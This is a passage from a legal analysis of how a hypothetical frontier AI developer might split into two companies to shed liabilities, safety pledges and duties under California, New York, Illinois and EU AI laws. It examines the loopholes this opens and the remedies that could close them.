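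California is a creditor too, but the sum is small enough that OldLab might just pay it. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, caps penalties at $1m per violation, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). New York and Illinois will allow up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. NewLab has no earlier violations, so it might pay $1m where OldLab would have paid $3m. That $2m saving is too small to justify reorganising a company with revenue of $4bn.

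### Duties that fall on whoever trains a model

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires frontier developers to publish information about their models and report serious incidents. The larger developers must also publish and comply with a safety framework. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws would be fully in force when OldLab divides.

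The European Union's AI Act (2024) places similar duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, with stricter ones for models that pose systemic risk. The state definitions below come from SB 53, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended in 2026, and the engrossed text of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
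|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | A person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model | The same | A person who "trains, or initiates the training of" one | Whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | The same | The same | Systemic risk presumed above 10^25 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with revenue above $500m in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates | The same | The same | Providers of models with systemic risk |
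| Must the developer tell the state when a model changes owner? | No | Yes | Yes | No specific rule |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

The simplest version of OldLab's plan fails under these definitions. NewLab has the researchers and the computing contracts, so it will soon start a large training run, which will make it a frontier developer whatever the plan of division says. Two companies are affiliates if one controls the other or the same entity controls both. OldLab and NewLab have the same parent, so OldLab's $4bn counts towards NewLab's revenue test, and the fullest duties apply to NewLab from its first run.

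OldLab "has trained" a frontier model, so it remains a frontier developer under California and New York law. But that status means little because OldLab has no models left for a framework to cover. Illinois's law uses the present tense, so it may no longer cover OldLab at all.

Moving NewLab to another state would not help much either. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the laws apply to any developer whose models users in the three states can access, which in practice means every major developer in the world.

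Only public officials can bring the penalty cases. Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits, and only California's attorney general can seek civil penalties there, according to Wilson Sonsini. But California lets employees who work on safety risks sue for retaliation. If OldLab had dismissed an engineer for reporting a danger, she would have a claim for money and could challenge the division alongside the patients.

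### A company that only receives the weights

The state laws are weaker if NewLab runs a model it did not train. It received OldLab's weights on 1 March 2028 and has trained nothing yet, so on a literal reading it isn't a frontier developer. It could sell access to the model without publishing a transparency report. OldLab would still have to report serious incidents involving "its frontier models", but it no longer owns any and has no staff to notice an incident.

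The law is less clear if NewLab modifies the model. All three states add the computing power used in any later fine-tuning to that used in the original training run. Suppose OldLab planned a run of 3 × 10^26 operations and had completed 2.5 × 10^26 when it divided. NewLab finishes the run with another 0.5 × 10^26, half the threshold. The finished model is clearly a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold, and NewLab has not. The attorney general would answer that the rule for counting computing power includes the original run, whoever paid for it. No court has considered the question.

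A company that competes at the frontier trains new models often, so this gap would normally close within months. The company could keep it open by having one subsidiary train every model and sell the weights at cost to a sister company, which would deal with all the customers. Plastronics used the same arrangement to reduce Hwang's royalties. The training company would still need a safety framework. But the laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, and the group could argue that a sister company isn't a third party. On that reading, the only company that deploys the models is one that has never trained any.

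The New York and Illinois laws both define a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which covers two subsidiaries that follow one parent's plan. SB 53 has no such definition, but it directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. The scheme would probably fail if an attorney general challenged it, but a state would first have to detect it.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 addressed this problem directly. Anyone who received full intellectual property rights in a frontier model would have become its "large developer" and taken on the duties (New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025)). The rule applied only if the seller kept no rights, so OldLab could have avoided it by keeping a licence to use the model. On 27 March 2026 the governor signed an amendment she had negotiated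 with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It replaced the whole text before the law took effect and left out the rule about recipients.

The amended law at least makes developers disclose transfers. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a model in New York, and must renew it whenever ownership of the model is transferred. If its shares are not publicly traded, it must also name everyone who holds a stake of 5 per cent or more, or held one in the previous five years. Any material change to the filed information also requires a renewal, so OldLab could not avoid renewing by arguing that a Texas division transfers nothing. Illinois has nearly identical rules. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year.

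### A spin-off and the revenue test

OldLab's parent could instead give NewLab's shares to the public, so that no one controls both companies. NewLab would then have no affiliate with revenue, and its own 2027 revenue would be zero because it did not exist then. The laws test revenue in the preceding calendar year, so NewLab would not be a *large* frontier developer until 1 January 2029.

For those ten months NewLab would not need a safety framework, even while training the most powerful model in the world. It would still have to publish basic transparency reports and report serious incidents, but the penalties for breaking those duties apply only to large frontier developers, so NewLab could ignore the duties with little consequence. Illinois's audit requirement would also start later, since a company has 90 days after it first qualifies as large.

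An attorney general could argue that NewLab's business did have revenue in 2027 and that ignoring it would defeat the law's purpose. The argument is reasonable, but the text mentions only the developer and its affiliates, not predecessors. A founder who kept control of both companies would make them affiliates and lose the ten months. The gap is worth closing because it could arise by accident, when a company spins off its AI business for ordinary reasons. California's Department of Technology could propose a fix, since SB 53 requires it to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

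### The European definition

The EU's definition of a provider depends on who puts a model on the market. If NewLab trains a new model and sells it in Europe, it is plainly the provider. If NewLab instead releases a model that OldLab trained but never released, NewLab could argue that it did not develop the model. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, could reply with good reason that the model would then have no provider, because OldLab never placed it on the market.

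A model that OldLab had already sold in Europe is a harder case. The Act defines "placing on the market" as the *first* time a model becomes available there, so OldLab may remain the provider even though NewLab now runs the model. NewLab could also modify the model without becoming a provider, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines generally count a modifier as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original.

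The Act is stricter about AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market becomes that system's provider. Europe's legislators did not apply the same rule to general-purpose models.

European fines give a large company more reason to care which entity is responsible, because the maximum under the AI Act is 3 per cent of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $4bn, that is $120m. If the Commission could count only the shell's turnover, the maximum would fall to €15m. In a similar case under EU competition law, the European Court of Justice held in 2007 that a company that took over a tobacco business could be fined for a cartel its predecessor had joined, if the same public authority had controlled both. Nobody has yet tested whether that reasoning extends to the AI Act.

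### An undertaking to a regulator

OldLab's undertaking to the attorney general is a contract that NewLab did not sign. If NewLab releases a model without the safety board's approval, OldLab has not broken its promise, because OldLab has released nothing. OldLab would remain liable for a duty it had transferred, as Plastronics remained liable to Hwang, but this would help the state little, because OldLab's duty was to hold back its own releases, and a shell that releases nothing meets that duty.

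Fraudulent transfer law does not help either, unless OldLab would owe money for breaking the undertaking. The attorney general had a right to OldLab's compliance, and a court can't work out what share of NewLab's $30bn would satisfy that right.

The state can avoid the problem when it negotiates. It can require the parent and every subsidiary to sign, whereas only the nonprofit signed OpenAI's agreement with California. It can also make the terms binding on anyone who acquires the models and forbid both divisions and assignments without its consent.

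A court order is stronger than a contract. A federal injunction binds the defendant and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with it, so NewLab could be in contempt if it helped OldLab evade one. Courts can also sometimes impose a seller's duty on the buyer of its business. In *Golden State Bottling Co. v. NLRB* (1973), a company had bought a soft-drink business knowing that the seller had unlawfully dismissed a worker. The Supreme Court upheld an order making the buyer reinstate him and share liability for his lost pay. The Court was applying labour law, and the buyer had continued the business without interruption. If OldLab's undertaking were part of a judgment, the attorney general could cite that case against NewLab, which has the same staff doing the same work.

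### A pledge with no creditor

OldLab's pledge to stop training dangerous models is the obligation that matters most to the public and the easiest to leave behind. Suppose NewLab trains a model in 2029 that could help design a biological weapon. Its own framework commits it only to "consider" additional safeguards, and it continues training. Neither company has broken its word, because OldLab no longer trains models and NewLab never promised to stop.

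State law gives the pledge some force as long as the company that made it also does the work. California, New York and Illinois can each penalise a large frontier developer that fails to comply with "its own" framework. OldLab would have faced a penalty if it had continued the dangerous training run without dividing. After the division, NewLab must publish a framework, but the states leave the contents largely to NewLab. The framework must cover certain subjects, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside evaluators, but the states do not set a level of risk at which NewLab must stop.

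After the division, on a literal reading, NewLab does not even have to explain why its framework leaves out OldLab's pledge. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but NewLab's first framework does not change anything NewLab had published before.

A creditor who wanted to undo the division would need three things that the public lacks. The first is a right to payment, but a pledge to stop training promises nobody money. The second is a loss that a court can measure in money, so that it knows how much property to recover. The creditor must also want property back, whereas the public wants NewLab to behave differently. Even if a court returned the weights to OldLab, nobody could compel OldLab to keep its pledge, and it could sell the weights again at a fair price.

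Consumer protection law covers part of the gap. If NewLab used OldLab's brand and left the old framework on its website, customers could reasonably believe the pledge still applied, and the attorney general could sue over a misleading statement. SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. But NewLab can avoid this by publishing its own framework and clearly stating that it replaces the old one.

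A developer that wanted its pledge to survive a division could give someone a right to payment if the pledge were broken. Suppose OldLab's contract with a government department made the framework a term, bound any company that took over the service, and required OldLab to pay $50m if it continued a prohibited training run. The department would then have a creditor's reason to watch a division, and a claim if OldLab broke the pledge before dividing. The developer could also deposit the money with an outsider beforehand, much as Apache's lenders and insurers promised money in advance. A voluntary pledge usually has no such backing because the developer wants to be able to revise it.

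### The clause in California's vetoed bill

California's legislature considered how developers might use corporate structures to avoid liability before it passed SB 53. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. The enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have directed courts to "disregard corporate formalities and impose joint and several liability on affiliated entities", which means a claimant could collect the full amount from any one of them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were.

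The court had to find two things before it could do so:

- The affiliated companies, in setting up their structure, "took steps to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability".
- As a result, the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties, damages or an injunction.

This SB 1047 clause would have been much easier to use against NewLab than the existing remedies. Veil piercing normally reaches a company's owner, but NewLab is OldLab's sister company. A fraudulent transfer claim needs a creditor and has a time limit. The attorney general would have needed to show only why the group divided and how the division affected the state's remedies. The clause also covered injunctions, so OldLab's lack of staff would not have mattered. If OldLab had broken the act before dividing, a court could have ordered NewLab to remedy the violation.

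Most of the argument would have been over the word "unreasonably". Companies routinely set up subsidiaries to limit liability, and the bill was evidently not meant to condemn them all. NewLab's lawyers would have said that the division helped it to raise money. The court would probably have looked for the kind of evidence that persuaded Judge Gropper in the Tronox case, such as evidence of whether there was any business reason for leaving the old liabilities with the company that had no income.

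The clause also had limits that OldLab could have used. It applied only to affiliated companies, so it might not have covered a spin-off to public shareholders or a sale to an unrelated buyer. It covered liability under SB 1047 in a case brought by the attorney general, so the injured patients could not have invoked it. It would not have carried over OldLab's pledge, except where breaking the pledge also violated the act.

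New York's legislators copied the clause into an early print of the RAISE bill but dropped it before passing the bill in June 2025. None of the three state laws now on the books has a comparable clause, and neither does the EU AI Act. The state laws still use the word "affiliate", but only for counting revenue. New York's law also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm, so OldLab and NewLab could each blame the other.

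### Why divide when a company can rewrite its framework?

OldLab could have dropped its pledge without creating a new company. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, removed its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic did not need a plan of merger or anyone's consent. A division can take more than a year to plan and expose the company to a fraudulent transfer suit from every unpaid creditor.

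A company that wants only to escape a voluntary pledge has no reason to divide, because it can rewrite its framework. But rewriting a framework doesn't remove injury claims, penalties or a signed undertaking. A company that divides to deal with those could lose its pledges in the process without anyone deciding to break them, much as Inflection's commitments stayed behind when most of its staff went to Microsoft.

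Rewriting the framework is also more visible than dividing the company. OldLab would have to publish the change and its reasons under its own name, and journalists and employees could compare the two versions. NewLab can present its framework as the first policy of a new company. The press would probably make the comparison anyway for a company of OldLab's size, so dividing offers only a modest advantage.

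### Whether reputation follows the work

NewLab would also have to deal with OldLab's customers, staff and regulators. The researchers would remember what OldLab had promised, and some might refuse to move. A bank buying NewLab's model would ask about its safety policies and could insist on the old ones. Regulators already know who trains the leading models, so a new name would not confuse them for long. A developer needs a good reputation far more than a company that stopped making asbestos products decades ago does, because it must keep recruiting researchers and selling to cautious buyers.

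These pressures work best for people who deal with the company. A customer can switch suppliers if a model is unreliable, but the hospital patients never chose OldLab's model, and many of NewLab's customers would not pay more to protect strangers from an unlikely catastrophe. DuPont's reputation did not stop it from emitting PFOA for decades. Regulators can follow the work to NewLab, but their powers are limited. Under the state laws, they can fine NewLab for breaking its own framework but cannot make it adopt OldLab's.

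### Developers that could not pay in any case

Another objection is that a division would make little difference to the worst accidents, because an undivided developer could not pay for them either. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company that can lose only its assets has no financial reason to guard against larger losses, so it takes too little care and does too much risky work.

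Suppose one precaution would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that costs $100bn. The expected harm is $100m, so the precaution is worth buying at any price below that. Without a division, OldLab could lose at most about $30bn, so its expected loss is about $30m. If a division leaves the damages with an entity that has $200m, that entity's expected loss is $200,000.

| Cost of the precaution | Worth it for society? | Would undivided OldLab buy it? | Would a company with $200m buy it? |
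|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | Yes | No | No |
| $10m | Yes | Yes | No |
| $100,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The objection holds for the $50m precaution, which neither company would buy for financial reasons alone, but not for the $10m one. A division removes the incentive to take precautions that an undivided company would have paid for, and ordinary security and testing may include many of these. The calculation assumes that courts uphold the division. If claimants could reliably recover from the rest of the group, the incentive would largely return. The pollution studies suggest that companies do respond to such changes in who has to pay.

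In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argued that no court could make a developer pay after a large enough catastrophe, so the law has to act earlier. He proposed requiring developers to carry liability insurance and awarding punitive damages in smaller cases where the developer had also risked a disaster too large to insure or compensate. In the hospital attack, a court might add punitive damages to the patients' $2bn because the same weakness might have caused something far worse.

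Weil's proposal makes corporate structure more important, because the award has to come from a company that can pay it. If OldLab's group could leave such cases with a shell and then defeat or delay the fraudulent transfer suit, the punitive damages would have little effect on NewLab's decisions. Compulsory insurance is less vulnerable. An insurer outside the group would still owe the money after a division, as Apache's sureties did after Fieldwood's, and it would want to know about the division before renewing the policy. No insurer is likely to cover a loss of $100bn, but even a $2bn policy would have paid the hospital patients in full without a lawsuit over the transfer of the weights.
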